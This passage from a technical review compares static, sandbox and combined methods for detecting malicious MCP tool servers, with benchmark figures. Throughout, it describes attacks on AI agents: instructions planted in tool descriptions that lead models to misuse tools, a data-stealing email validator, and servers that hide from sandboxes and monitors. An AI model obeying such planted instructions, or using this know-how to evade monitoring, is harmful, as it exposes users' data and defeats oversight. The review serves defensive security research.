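| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 0/2 | 0/0 | 0/2 | 0% |

The result for combinations of tools is the most convincing. The researchers confirmed 19 cases, from nine of the 100 servers, in which a sequence of tools had a harmful effect. For each case, they also tried the last tool by itself with a range of inputs and couldn't reproduce the effect, so the combination was necessary under the conditions they tested.

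SCAN-MCP has a large lead in precision, but the test probably favors it. Each of its reports includes the sequence of calls and predicted effect that the analyst needs to confirm it, while a Semgrep alert only identifies a line of code that matches a pattern. Semgrep's 19% is also surprisingly low compared with the 90% that Li and Gao measured for MCPInspect, which uses Semgrep. Part of the gap must come from MCPInspect's focus on code inside tools. Li and Gao also used a different standard, since they counted vulnerable servers and confirmed them by reading the code, without having to produce an effect in a sandbox.

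Precision also doesn't measure what a scanner missed. The unaided model had 44 confirmed single-tool findings that SCAN-MCP lacked, and AI-Infra-Guard had 43. Together with SCAN-MCP's 105, the model's 44 make at least 149 real flaws in single tools, so SCAN-MCP found at most 70% of them. A directory with enough review time would do better to run several scanners than to pick the most precise one.

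Experiments with parts of SCAN-MCP switched off support the same conclusion. Without its filters, the tool made 519 reports instead of 150. Analysts confirmed 168 of them, a precision of only 32%, but these included all 124 flaws confirmed with the filters on. The filters therefore removed 325 reports that analysts could not confirm, along with 44 real flaws. That trade-off suits a survey of thousands of servers, but a bank vetting one server before connecting it to customer accounts might prefer the longer list.

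Removing slicing weakened SCAN-MCP more. Without it, the tool made 215 reports, of which the researchers confirmed 46, and found no combinations.

Across all 10,121 servers in the collection, SCAN-MCP made 27,123 reports, 8,422 of them about combinations. The sample doesn't quite support taking 83% of these as real, because servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the combination reports in the full collection and none in the sample. Nobody has therefore measured how reliable the scanner is on large servers.

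### Flaws are not malice

SCAN-MCP's threat model assumes that the server's author is honest but careless, and that the attacker is an outsider who uses the server to do harm. Its 124 confirmed findings are therefore vulnerabilities, and they don't measure how well SCAN-MCP, or any of the scanners it was compared with, detects a server whose author is the attacker. The same is true of MCP-BiFlow's result of 30 out of 32.

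The score of zero for Cisco's scanner is hard to interpret. In the mode that Zha and colleagues used, it looks for tools whose code doesn't match their description, but a tool that openly offers to run any command can be dangerous even when the two match. Both of the scanner's reports were false alarms. It flagged an ordinary use of an API key, and it attributed code to a tool that the server didn't offer. A directory could easily tolerate two false alarms in 100 servers.

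On the other hand, the 100 servers had 754 tools. At the rate that Shi and colleagues measured, about 75 of the tools should have had some mismatch with their description. Cisco's scanner may sensibly ignore harmless mismatches by design, or it may miss most mismatches, including harmful ones. We can't tell which from this comparison because it didn't include any servers known to be malicious.

The direct approach is to have a language model look for malice in the code. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, describes trying this in *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025). It had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each of 17,845 repositories that probably contained MCP servers. The first prompt covered vulnerabilities of every kind and produced too many results to deal with after a few hundred repositories. VirusTotal then instructed the model to look specifically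 for signs of intentional harm and to justify its conclusion. The model marked 1,408 repositories, nearly 8%, as likely designed to be malicious.

Manual checks found that some of the marked projects were researchers' demonstrations and many were tiny example programs without basic security features. The model had assumed these holes were deliberate because no competent developer would leave them by accident. VirusTotal concluded that it "seems to trust human developers too much". The company didn't say how many projects were actually malicious, so the 8% shows only how many the model found suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind current models, and a newer one would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. It would still make some, since careless and malicious developers can write the same code.

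The best evidence that reading code can reveal malicious servers is still the test by Zhao and colleagues, in which AI-Infra-Guard caught 37 of the 40 servers with harmful code. The same program, in a different set-up, made 191 reports on the 100 real servers. At that rate, reviewers of a 10,000-server directory would have to read about 19,000 reports to find perhaps a dozen malicious servers.

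## The case for running the server in a sandbox and watching it

An analyst who runs the email validator in a sandbox can observe what it does, whereas static alerts mostly describe what its code could do. If the validator opens a fake address book and then sends data to an unknown machine, the sandbox records both events.

Disguising the code also helps an attacker less when the server is run and watched, because code that a scanner can't read still has to open the address book to steal it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which presents a runtime detector for malicious machine-learning models, makes this argument in its title.

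The evidence from a running server also looks the same in every programming language. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Python and JavaScript servers make the same system calls, so one monitor can watch both. For instance, mcp-sec-audit can't read JavaScript code, but it found risky capabilities in all seven JavaScript servers that Huang and colleagues ran in its sandbox. Records taken in the kernel are also harder for an attacker to evade or alter than logs kept by ordinary programs, according to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026).

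### How mcp-sec-audit runs a server

The dynamic half of mcp-sec-audit works like this:

1. **Start the server in a container.** It uses Docker, software that gives a program its own file system and a restricted view of the machine.
2. **Connect to the server.** A Python program takes the place of the host's client and completes the older protocol's opening handshake.
3. **Send test inputs.** The program calls the tools with arguments that imitate attacks, such as a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. This technique is known as fuzzing.
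4. **Record the server's behaviour.** Meanwhile, a monitor attached to the container records system calls, file activity and network connections.
5. **Parse the log.** The monitor writes its events in a standard format for security logs. An analyser then searches them for evidence of capabilities such as running commands, using files or opening connections.
6. **Calculate a risk score.** The program weights its confidence in each capability, adds up the results and converts the total to a rating from low to critical. It also recommends restrictions, such as giving the server read-only access to files.

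The monitor uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing its source code. According to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), each program attaches to a hook, a predefined point in the kernel, and runs when a particular event occurs. At some hooks, the program runs before a sensitive operation finishes and can block it. At others, such as tracepoints, it runs after the event and can only record it. Recording is enough for an analyst, and blocking can spoil a test if the server stops before doing anything more revealing.

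The test inputs are better suited to finding carelessly written tools than malicious ones. An email validator that receives a file path may reject it as an invalid address and never run the code that steals contacts. An analyst looking for theft should also send the tool ordinary email addresses.

The practice servers for outdated packages and malicious tools got the same total score as three others, probably because of things that all five do whenever they run. The underlying log is therefore more useful than the total.

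### What the record would show for the email validator

Suppose an analyst puts a fake address book in the container and asks the malicious validator to check a well-formed address. The validator looks up the address's domain, opens the address book, connects to an outside machine, sends it some data and replies that the address is valid.

A legitimate validator might also make the outside connection, since some validators query the recipient's mail server to check whether a mailbox exists. Opening the address book is much harder to explain, but only because the tool is supposed to check a single address. The contacts-backup tool would leave nearly the same record, and mcp-sec-audit would report file reading and network use for both tools.

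Real servers show how ambiguous a connection can be. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, ran 33 of them with a system called SandScope and compared their network activity with the capabilities that their tools declared:

| Network use | Servers |
|---|---|
| Declared and observed | 5 |
| Declared but not observed | 14 |
| Observed but not declared | 4 |
| Neither | 10 |

Four of the nine servers with observed network activity hadn't declared any. One of the four had a desktop-configuration tool that tried to reach a host providing browser support, which could easily be the result of an incomplete description rather than an attack. The 14 servers that declared network use but showed none aren't suspicious either, because the test may not have triggered it.

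Recognisable fake data can strengthen the evidence. SandScope plants a different marker in the server's environment variables, in a file and in the arguments of each call, then searches the server's responses for the markers. It found them in the responses of 12 of the 33 servers. One server returned a marker from an environment variable, where real servers often keep passwords. Another only repeated its input in an error message, which is normal.

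In a test on 30 purpose-built programs, SandScope flagged 16 of the 18 it should have flagged and raised no false alarms. The two it missed were meant to connect to an attacker's server, but left no sign of this in the output that SandScope checks. The malicious validator also leaves no sign there, because it sends the contacts over the network and returns only the word "valid". SandScope could log the connection if the analyst turned on network monitoring, but the log wouldn't show that the connection carried the contacts.

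### Three places to put the recorder

An analyst can record the messages between host and server, the functions that run inside the server, or the system calls the server makes.

| Level | What it records | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol messages | Tool lists, calls with their arguments, and results | Files and connections that the server uses without mentioning them |
| Program functions | Which function ran and what data it handled | Activity in code that the recorder isn't attached to |
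| System calls | Files opened, programs started and network addresses contacted | The purpose of an action, or the contents of encrypted traffic |

Protocol messages are the easiest to read, and they are more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) logs them because that account can omit a tool call or describe it wrongly. But the validator's messages show nothing wrong, because the client sends an address and gets back a correct answer.

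Recording function calls can reveal more than either of the other levels. A program usually encrypts data before handing it to the kernel, so a system-call monitor shows that the validator sent something but not what it sent. A recorder attached to the encryption function could capture the contacts themselves. However, someone has to build such recorders for each language and library, and they run inside the suspect program, which could interfere with them.

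Monitoring system calls works for servers written in any language and is hard to evade, but a list of calls shows little about why anything happened. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* therefore describes a detector that combines function recorders, which supply the context, with eBPF, which supplies the file paths, network addresses and ports.

The analyst also needs to match the system calls to the tool call that caused them. If the validator opens the address book just after a request to check an address, the analyst knows which tool to examine. Slides from the MCP Dev Summit, a developers' conference, propose recording which process handles each request and tracking every process it starts, so that eBPF can link their system calls to the request without changing the server. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF for a similar purpose, linking an agent's exchanges with its language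 model to their effects on the system.

### A test of system-call evidence

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind of evidence. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out tasks inside Docker containers, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. About half of the sessions used tool servers, and for these the researchers wrote malicious changes by hand into the code of 31 real servers. The other sessions involved attacks such as poisoned files and web pages. The researchers recorded system calls with strace, an older Linux program, instead of eBPF, and logged about 3,500 events per session.

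They then trained detectors on the records. For the tool servers, they compared these detectors with the pattern rules in Cisco's mcp-scanner, which read only the metadata. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of sessions each detector flagged among the 1,140 that had no successful attack.

| Detector | Evidence | Share of 731 attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | Tool metadata | 15.9% | 16.3% |
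| XGBoost (a statistical model) | System calls, metadata and agent transcript | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a small language model) | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% |

Cisco's metadata scanner did no better than chance. No metadata scanner could have done well here, because 52 of the 82 malicious changes left the metadata unchanged. The Llama detector caught nearly everything without using the metadata.

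That result overstates the method's performance, though, because the detector had trained on the same kinds of attack. King and colleagues also tested it on kinds left out of its training. It still did very well, with a 0.92 probability of giving a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

The detector's score fell to 0.76 when the researchers retrained it with most network addresses and the names of temporary files hidden. Some drop is reasonable, because the address a server connects to is legitimate evidence. But the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the detector may have partly learned the addresses and file names they happened to use, and real attackers would use others.

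Ready-made rules did much worse. King and colleagues applied the default rules from Falco, a widely used Linux security monitor, and these flagged every session, malicious or not. Claude Code routinely starts shells, reads system files and writes hidden temporary files, all of which would look suspicious on an ordinary web server. A sandbox with a simple test client in place of the full host should produce fewer of these false alarms. If the sandbox runs the full host, the analyst needs a record of what the host normally does.

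### Code that never runs during the test

King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the attack visibly took effect, so the detectors' high scores don't account for attacks that were present but never triggered. Counting those sessions as malicious too lowered the scores of seven trained detectors by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the detector and the evidence it used.

The most serious objection to dynamic analysis is that a test reveals only the behaviour it triggers. A validator that steals contacts only under particular conditions will look harmless in a test that doesn't meet them. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) notes the same problem in malware analysis, where sandbox runs are typically short and may miss behaviour that needs special conditions.

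Sandbox testing works better when the inputs fit the tool, so SandScope uses each tool's argument schema to choose them. It fills path arguments with the path of a planted file and number arguments with a small number. After a first, shallow scan, Tan and colleagues made these deeper calls and found the 12 servers that returned planted text. SandScope still skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest destructive actions, and it can't test tools that need a real account or several steps of preparation. It also puts marker text in ordinary text fields, so the email validator would probably receive something that isn't an email address.

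A language model could write more plausible inputs. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a sandbox for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent can load. In the sandbox, an agent reads each skill's files, creates harmless dummy inputs where necessary and tries the skill out. The same approach should work for tool servers. Tests are also quick to repeat once a server starts reliably. SandScope's successful shallow scans took a median of 3.2 seconds, so a directory could run many variations.

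A clean run still doesn't prove that a server is safe, and both Tan and colleagues and *The Devil Wears Markdown* warn against reading it that way. A recorded theft is strong evidence that a server is malicious, but a test that records no malicious behaviour is only weak evidence that it is safe. A report that gives both results as a single score hides this difference.

### Servers that behave well while someone is watching

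Some malware looks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing if it finds them. A server might also ignore a fake address book or a newly created account that no real person would have.

Studies suggest that ordinary malware often shows little or no behaviour in a sandbox. In *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), researchers ran known malicious programs in CAPE, an open-source sandbox, with antivirus software switched off. The share of samples that produced a detailed record of behaviour ranged from 94% in one malware family to zero in another, which had 200 samples. Evasion may not explain all of the missing records, since several families needed an old Windows component that the researchers had to install separately.

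Analysts can respond by changing the sandbox. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) presents a framework that runs a sample, uses a language model to help identify what is suppressing its behaviour, adjusts the sandbox and tries again. The framework revealed behaviour in known malware that ordinary sandbox runs had missed. Fake data doesn't need to be perfect, because a system-call record can include failed attempts. The record can still expose a validator that looks for an address book in the wrong place.

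No test before installation can catch a later rug pull, so someone has to keep monitoring the server after it is installed. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) proposes a defence that compares a server's later responses with those from an early period when it behaved well. Most of its checks take milliseconds, and only some responses have to go to a language model. However, it examines only what the server returns, and the validator's responses would look the same before and after it began stealing contacts. Continued system-call monitoring would be more likely to catch the theft, but by then the server has access to the real address book and may have stolen the contacts before anyone reads the alert.

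### Harm done through the model

In CrowdStrike's example, a statistics server's tool description led the model to copy an outsider on emails. The statistics server only provided its tool list, and the legitimate email server only sent the emails the model requested, so system-call records of both servers would show nothing suspicious.

The solution is to run a model in the sandbox too, in either a real or a simulated host, and to record its decisions along with the system calls. King and colleagues recorded sessions that can be used to compare these two kinds of evidence. The table shows the same measure as before, averaged over ten detectors, but this time for kinds of attack that were in their training data.

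| Attack | Metadata and agent transcript | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying sensitive data into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planting misleading references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the model's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The copying never appears in the transcript, so detectors that read only the transcript and metadata do barely better than guessing. The planted references work through text and produce no distinctive system calls. Using both kinds of evidence gave good results on all three attacks, which is a strong reason to record both. However, King and colleagues say that attacks which only alter the content of a tool's response leave no signature in either record. Detecting a weather server that returns false forecasts, for example, requires checking the forecasts themselves.

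### Containing a hostile server

Dynamic analysis means deliberately running code that may be hostile. This is risky, but users already take the same risk with less protection whenever they install a local server.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container or virtual machine, with a mostly read-only file system, a list of permitted network destinations, and limits on memory and processing power. The server should inherit no passwords or environment variables from the host machine. An analyst can apply these rules and then add fake passwords for the server to find.

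If the sandbox blocks every network connection, the validator's first attempt to send the contacts fails, and the analyst may not see what the validator would have done next. But allowing connections means a malicious server can attack other machines. King and colleagues avoided both problems by intercepting all traffic leaving the container and making the connections appear to succeed.

A container alone may not be strong enough. King and colleagues treat recording and containment as separate problems, and warn that a capable agent may escape a badly configured or flawed container. They used only fake credentials and reserved network addresses so that an escape would do little harm. mcp-sec-audit's monitoring needs a privileged Docker container, which removes many of the barriers between the container and its host machine. Anyone using it on a server they seriously suspect should run the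 whole setup inside a disposable virtual machine. Its eBPF monitor works only on Linux, so users of other systems need a Linux virtual machine anyway.

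## The case for comparing declared purpose with observed behaviour

A sandbox record usually can't show that the email validator sent the contacts, but the validator's code can. Running the server also helps with code analysis, because a server may contain hundreds of functions and a run shows which of them handle an ordinary user's request.

Even together, the two methods don't establish that sending the contacts is wrong, since the contacts-backup tool does the same for a legitimate purpose. Hosts don't compare a server's behaviour with its declared function. Zhao and colleagues tested malicious servers on ten combinations of host and model, and the servers with harmful start-up or tool code succeeded in every trial. They attribute this to the missing comparison and want directories to make it before they publish a server.

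### Lessons from malicious packages

Researchers first combined static and dynamic analysis to look for malicious packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. *PROFMAL* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of packages that can mislead a detector relying on only one of these methods.

One package steals information about the user's machine. It hides the names of the operations it uses by computing them at run time, so static analysis can follow the data from call to call but cannot identify what the calls do. Running the package reveals the operations.

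The other package is harmless. It prints the name of the operating system, lists the disks and tests the network connection. A recording of its behaviour looks much like data theft, because the program gathers information about the machine and then contacts an outside address. The code shows that the network request contains none of that information.

An earlier detector, *DONAPI* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), combines static and dynamic analysis by using the first to decide which packages to run. It examines each package's installation commands and code, then sends suspicious or disguised packages to a sandbox. There, a modified version of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) records calls to 132 built-in functions, and DONAPI compares their order with known sequences of malicious behaviour. On 1,159 malicious and 3,000 harmless packages, it had a precision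 of 98.9% and a recall of 91.6%.

PROFMAL combines static and dynamic analysis in a single graph. It first maps a package's operations and the data passing between them, marking the calls it can't identify from the code. It then runs the package to identify those calls and adds the results to the graph. A trained classifier uses the completed graph to classify the package as malicious or benign. In three months of monitoring new packages, PROFMAL found 496 previously unreported malicious ones.

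PROFMAL did less well in someone else's test. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, compared 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. These three results matter most here:

| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROFMAL | Code and runs | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| GuardDog | Code and package information | 97.0% | 89.9% |
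| IntelGuard | Code, read by a language model | 98.2% | 93.8% |

PROFMAL missed more malicious packages than two detectors that don't run any code. Guo and colleagues explain that attacks confined to installation scripts leave little code for PROFMAL to build its graph from. In their own test, PROFMAL's developers had excluded packages whose malicious behaviour they couldn't trigger, which probably inflated its measured recall. IntelGuard ranked first among all the detectors. It gives its model similar examples of known malware and has it judge whether the code's behaviour fits the package's stated purpose.

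Adding one detector's alerts to another's can also make the results worse. Guo and colleagues paired GuardDog with a scanner that flags almost any use of a sensitive operation, and counted an alert from either one. The second scanner added 665 correct detections and 6,015 false alarms, and precision fell from 97% to 50%. For a combination to be worth much, each method has to be used to interpret the other's evidence.

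DONAPI and PROFMAL watch only what happens when a user installs a package or another program loads it. That is sensible on npm, where DONAPI reports that over 90% of malicious packages act at those stages. But the email validator can wait until a model calls it, so a detector for tool servers has to call the tools as well.

### How Connor examines a server

Connor is the detector that Huang, Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026. Six of its eight developers had worked on PROFMAL. It examines a server as follows:

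1. **Check the launch command.** Before starting the server, Connor splits the command in its configuration into parts and uses 425 patterns to mark risky elements. A language model then judges whether the parts do more than install and start the server. If they look malicious, Connor stops there.
2. **Extract each tool's purpose.** A model reads the tool's description and argument schema, and separates what the tool is for from any instructions planted there to control an agent. Connor keeps the cleaned purpose as the standard for judging the tool's behaviour.
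3. **Write user requests.** From that purpose, a model writes several requests that ordinary users might make. Some ask for the result directly, some describe a goal and some mention the tool by name.
4. **Run the requests in a simulated host.** An agent receives each request and can use the server's tools along with 13 built-in ones, modelled on Cursor's, for jobs such as reading files and running commands. Connor records what the agent's model reads, which tools it calls and which functions in the server's code those calls trigger.
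5. **Cut out the relevant code.** For each triggered function, Connor extracts a slice. This contains the lines that the function's arguments affect, the lines that determine its result and the lines connected to sensitive operations such as network requests. A model summarises the slice, including where data goes and under what conditions the sensitive operations happen.
6. **Judge each step.** Another prompt gives a model the tool's purpose, its assessments of earlier steps and the record of the current one, including the code summary. The model allows the step, issues a warning or blocks it. A block ends the test and marks the server as malicious, while a warning leaves the decision to the user.

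Suppose Connor examines the malicious email validator. The launch command is ordinary, and the extracted purpose is to check whether an email address is valid. When asked to check an address, the agent calls the tool and gets a correct answer. Nothing in that exchange is suspicious, but the slice shows the tool sending the address book to an outside machine, which checking an address doesn't require. Connor should block the validator and allow the contacts-backup tool.

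The assessments of earlier steps help detect attacks that take more than one call. A call that reads a password file may be reasonable on its own, and so may a later call that contacts an outside server. A judge that has the assessment of the first call when it evaluates the second can recognise the combination as theft.

Connor observes less than sandboxes that record system calls. It monitors the agent's decisions and the messages to and from the tools, but infers what happens inside a tool from the code. Reading the code helps when a theft depends on conditions that the test doesn't meet, because once a request triggers the function, the slice can include the lines that didn't run and the conditions for running them. Connor doesn't examine a function this way if no request triggers it, and Huang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss malicious code the test never exercises.

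The declared purpose also comes from the server's author, who may be the attacker. Removing planted commands doesn't remove a plausible excuse, such as the restaurant-booking tool's reason for requesting health data, and Connor might accept that excuse as part of the purpose. Honest authors can cause the opposite problem by writing incomplete descriptions, which make ordinary behaviour look like a deviation. Shi and colleagues found that such mismatches are common, so Connor depends on its judge to overlook the harmless ones.

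### Equal recall, fewer false alarms

Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested Connor on 134 malicious servers and 130 benign ones from public marketplaces. They compared it with three other detectors, including the metadata scanner mcp-scan.

Another was Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which looks for nine kinds of risk and reports a security level, a score and a list of problems. The last was MCPScan, a different program from mcp-scan, made by the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group. It traces data through the code and across files, checks the metadata and has a language model judge the risk. AI-Infra-Guard, MCPScan and Connor's analysis all used GPT-5, so the choice of model doesn't explain the differences between them.

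The number of honest servers flagged is exact for Connor. For the others, it follows from their precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Honest servers flagged (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 98.4% | 91.1% | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 81.8% | 91.0% | About 27 |
| MCPScan | 75.0% | 69.4% | About 31 |
| mcp-scan | 60.5% | 58.2% | About 51 |

Connor and AI-Infra-Guard each detected 122 of the 134 malicious servers, so Connor's only gain over AI-Infra-Guard is in false alarms. It flagged under 2% of the honest servers, compared with about 21% for AI-Infra-Guard. Connor also raised far fewer alerts than the other three detectors on 1,672 marketplace servers.

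Many of the other detectors' false alarms came from treating a capability or a flaw as malice. AI-Infra-Guard flagged passwords left in the code and ordinary instructions for the model. MCPScan flagged tools that ran system commands and tools that read from a file path or web address they were given. mcp-scan reported data leaks that an agent could cause in theory but that never happened in a run. A tool's purpose could explain many of these operations, and a run can show whether a suspected leak occurs.

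Connor itself raised two false alarms. One was for a music downloader that would fetch a file from any web address. The judge classified the missing restriction as malicious, although it was at most a vulnerability. The other was for an image tool that returned nothing, so the agent tried to download the image with one of the host's built-in tools. Connor attributed this download to the server. Simulating an agent can therefore create suspicious behaviour as well as reveal it.

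mcp-scan's recall of 58.2% looks odd beside the test by Zhao and colleagues, in which it caught four of 120 malicious servers. The servers were different, but so was the scoring. Zhao and colleagues required a scanner to identify the attack, whereas Huang, Zhao and colleagues accepted any mcp-scan alert on a malicious server. mcp-scan also flagged 39% of the honest servers, so many of its correct detections may have been for the wrong reason.

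AI-Infra-Guard may have benefited in the same way, since any high-risk alert counted in its favour. Connor raised only two alerts on benign servers, so it can't have gained much from stray alerts. Connor's real advantage in recognising attacks may therefore be larger than its advantage in recall.

### Why tool inputs and outputs aren't enough

Huang, Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of Connor and repeated the test:

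| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.4% | 91.1% |
| No check of the launch command | 98.3% | 86.6% |
| No separation of purpose from planted instructions | 97.4% | 85.1% |
| No code summaries | 86.4% | 28.4% |

Without the code summaries, Connor detected only about 38 of the 134 malicious servers. The judge still received the agent's requests, the arguments it passed to the tools and the results they returned. But these all look normal when the email validator steals contacts, so any monitor that reads only the messages between host and server would also miss this kind of theft. The results of King and colleagues on secret copying support the same conclusion.

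Connor's precision also fell without the code, because the judge misclassified harmless supporting operations as deviations. The code therefore helps clear benign servers as well as detect malicious ones.

The result doesn't prove that an analyst has to read the code, because a system-call recorder might also expose the theft. Huang, Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version of Connor that replaced the code summaries with such a recorder.

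Connor's evaluation also didn't test a version that skips running the server, because Connor's later steps depend on that run. This leaves a large gap in the case for combining static and dynamic analysis. AI-Infra-Guard caught just as many malicious servers by reading files, which suggests that running the server did little for recall overall. Running it may have helped reduce false alarms, but so may the comparison with each tool's declared purpose, which doesn't require a run. Testing a version that reads all the code and compares it with the declared purpose, without running the server, would help separate the two explanations.

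Removing Connor's other parts reduced detection less. Without the launch-command check, it caught six fewer servers, and the test set contained exactly six servers built to attack through their configuration. When Connor no longer separated a tool's purpose from planted instructions, it caught eight fewer. The planted text became part of the purpose against which behaviour was judged, so some malicious actions seemed consistent with it, and the judge issued warnings where it should have blocked.

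Giving the model each tool's full code instead of a slice left precision and recall unchanged but raised the cost of the test from $48.60 to $139.70, or from about 18 to 53 cents per server. A directory could afford either, though the difference would add up over repeated scans.

### Testing Connor on other people's attacks

Connor's developers wrote 114 of the 134 malicious servers themselves. They listed the places where an attacker could plant text or code, then traced the routes from there to harm. To keep the list manageable, they limited each attack to two tools, three altered components and two rounds of model decisions. This gave 19 routes, on which they based the 114 servers. One researcher designed each attack, and another checked whether a different technique would work better.

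The limit on rounds seems reasonable. When the team added a third round to three of the routes, the average success rate fell from 69% to 58%. Longer attacks give the model more chances to refuse or make a mistake.

This dataset is good for finding gaps because it covers many kinds of attack evenly. Huang, Zhao and colleagues say it isn't meant to represent what real attackers do, because researchers had publicly disclosed only a handful of malicious servers. Connor's recall of 91.1% is therefore mostly an average over equally weighted attack routes. If most real attackers simply put harmful code in a tool, Connor's performance on that route matters far more than the average.

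The team may also have built a detector suited to its own idea of an attack. The developers reply that Connor doesn't learn from the dataset and that its instructions describe general threats, not particular attacks. That is a fair defence, but the 20 malicious servers from other people are a better check.

Connor missed 12 malicious servers in total, nine of those 20 and three that its own developers wrote. Its recall was therefore 55% on the 20 and about 97% on its developers' servers.

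Eight of the nine misses were outside Connor's stated scope, which covers damage such as stealing data, taking control of a machine or destroying files. Some of the eight were demonstrations that leaked only made-up data written into their code, so excluding them is reasonable. Others deliberately returned false information, such as invented stock prices. Excluding these is harder to justify, because a user who trusted them could lose money.

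Connor issued warnings for servers of both kinds, but the test counted only blocks. Counting warnings would raise Connor's recall but might also raise the number of false alarms. The researchers don't report how often benign servers received a warning in this test.

Within its scope, Connor detected 11 of the 12 outside servers. This is encouraging, but 12 is a very small sample. If these servers were a random selection of such attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%.

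The twelfth server had an instruction hidden in a tool's description, but the simulated agent didn't follow it, so the judge had no deviation to find. The three misses among the team's own servers probably have the same cause, because the researchers' other explanations for misses apply to the out-of-scope attacks.

Connor's second step looks for this kind of planted text but uses the result to clean up the purpose rather than to flag the server, which seems to waste evidence. Reporting the text as a warning would be an easy improvement. It would cause some false alarms, as Lusk's rules did, but a reviewer could read the extracted text and decide.

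### Simulated agents and newer models

The developers tried to reduce such misses by choosing an agent that was especially vulnerable to attack. Before testing Connor, they had run their malicious servers on Cursor with five models and on Claude Desktop with two. The attacks succeeded most often with Claude Sonnet 4.0, so the developers used that model in the simulated host.

In Cursor, instructions planted in a tool's description led Sonnet 4.0 to misuse the host's built-in tools in 67% of trials and GPT-5 to do so in 40%. In Claude Desktop, the same attacks never succeeded with either Claude model tested. Attacks split between a description and a tool's code worked better, with success rates of 67% to 100% across all seven combinations of host and model. All the models date from 2025, so these rates don't show how current models would respond.

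Attacks placed entirely in a server's code or launch command succeeded in every trial, whatever the host or model. This result should last longer, because such attacks don't need to persuade the model. The harm happens when the host starts the server or the model makes an ordinary call. More cautious models therefore reduce the danger from planted instructions much more than the danger from malicious code.

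A simulated host also misses more attacks when its model is more cautious, because if the agent ignores a planted instruction, the attack doesn't happen and the judge has only normal behaviour to assess. Analysts could keep using an older model that is easier to fool, as Connor's developers in effect did, or run the same requests with several models. A server that harms only easily fooled agents is still malicious, even if most users' models would resist it.

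An agent that follows malicious instructions more readily won't expose an attack if the test requests don't trigger it. Connor generates requests for one tool at a time, so it may never produce the sequence of calls needed to trigger an attack spread over several tools. Its developers also offer it as a monitor between a real host and its servers, where it would observe the sequences that users actually cause. In that setting, a block is useful only if it comes before the harmful call.

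## Which servers each method can examine

A static analyser needs source code in a language it supports, and a dynamic analyser needs servers that start. Many servers don't meet one of these requirements, so even a very accurate detector may examine only a fraction of a directory.

### A test on nine practice servers

Huang and colleagues ran both the static and dynamic analyses of mcp-sec-audit on nine deliberately insecure practice servers from Appsecco, a security company. SourcePulse's short description of these servers, *vulnerable-mcp-servers-lab*, lists varied flaws, including unsafe code execution, outdated packages and a name that imitates another server's.

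| Practice server | Language | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe file and command access | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Unfiltered text from Wikipedia | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Unsafe code execution | JavaScript | 0 | 65.3 |
| Exposed secrets and personal data | JavaScript | 0 | 62.3 |
| Planted instructions, local server | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 |
| Planted instructions, remote server | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 |
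| Malicious tools | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 |
| Lookalike name | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 |
| Outdated packages | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 |

Static analysis flagged both Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript servers, while dynamic analysis flagged all nine. Because mcp-sec-audit can't read JavaScript, its static analysis would have scored those seven servers zero whatever their code contained. The result therefore reflects the program's missing JavaScript support and isn't evidence about static analysis in general.

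The perfect result for dynamic analysis is also weak evidence, because Huang and colleagues counted a server as detected if the program found any risky capability, and they tested no harmless servers. Five of the JavaScript servers had very different flaws but scored exactly 60.7, probably because of routine activity such as loading their own files. The server built to execute unsafe code scored only 4.6 points more than the one with outdated packages. If a harmless JavaScript server also scored about 60, the score would be useless for telling servers apart. Huang and colleagues could easily have checked this by running one.

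Huang and colleagues also report that scores rose by an average of 36.2 points from static to dynamic analysis, but the individual scores give an average rise of 52.2. Neither figure is informative, because seven of the nine static scores are zeros for code that static analysis never examined. On the two Python servers, which both methods examined, scores rose by about 19 points. This shows that dynamic analysis gave higher scores, but not that it was more accurate.

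### Which languages matter

Zha and colleagues recorded the languages of the 10,121 servers that they collected between April and July 2025:

| Language | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| TypeScript | 57% |
| Python | 44% |
| JavaScript | 6% |
| Go | 0.7% |
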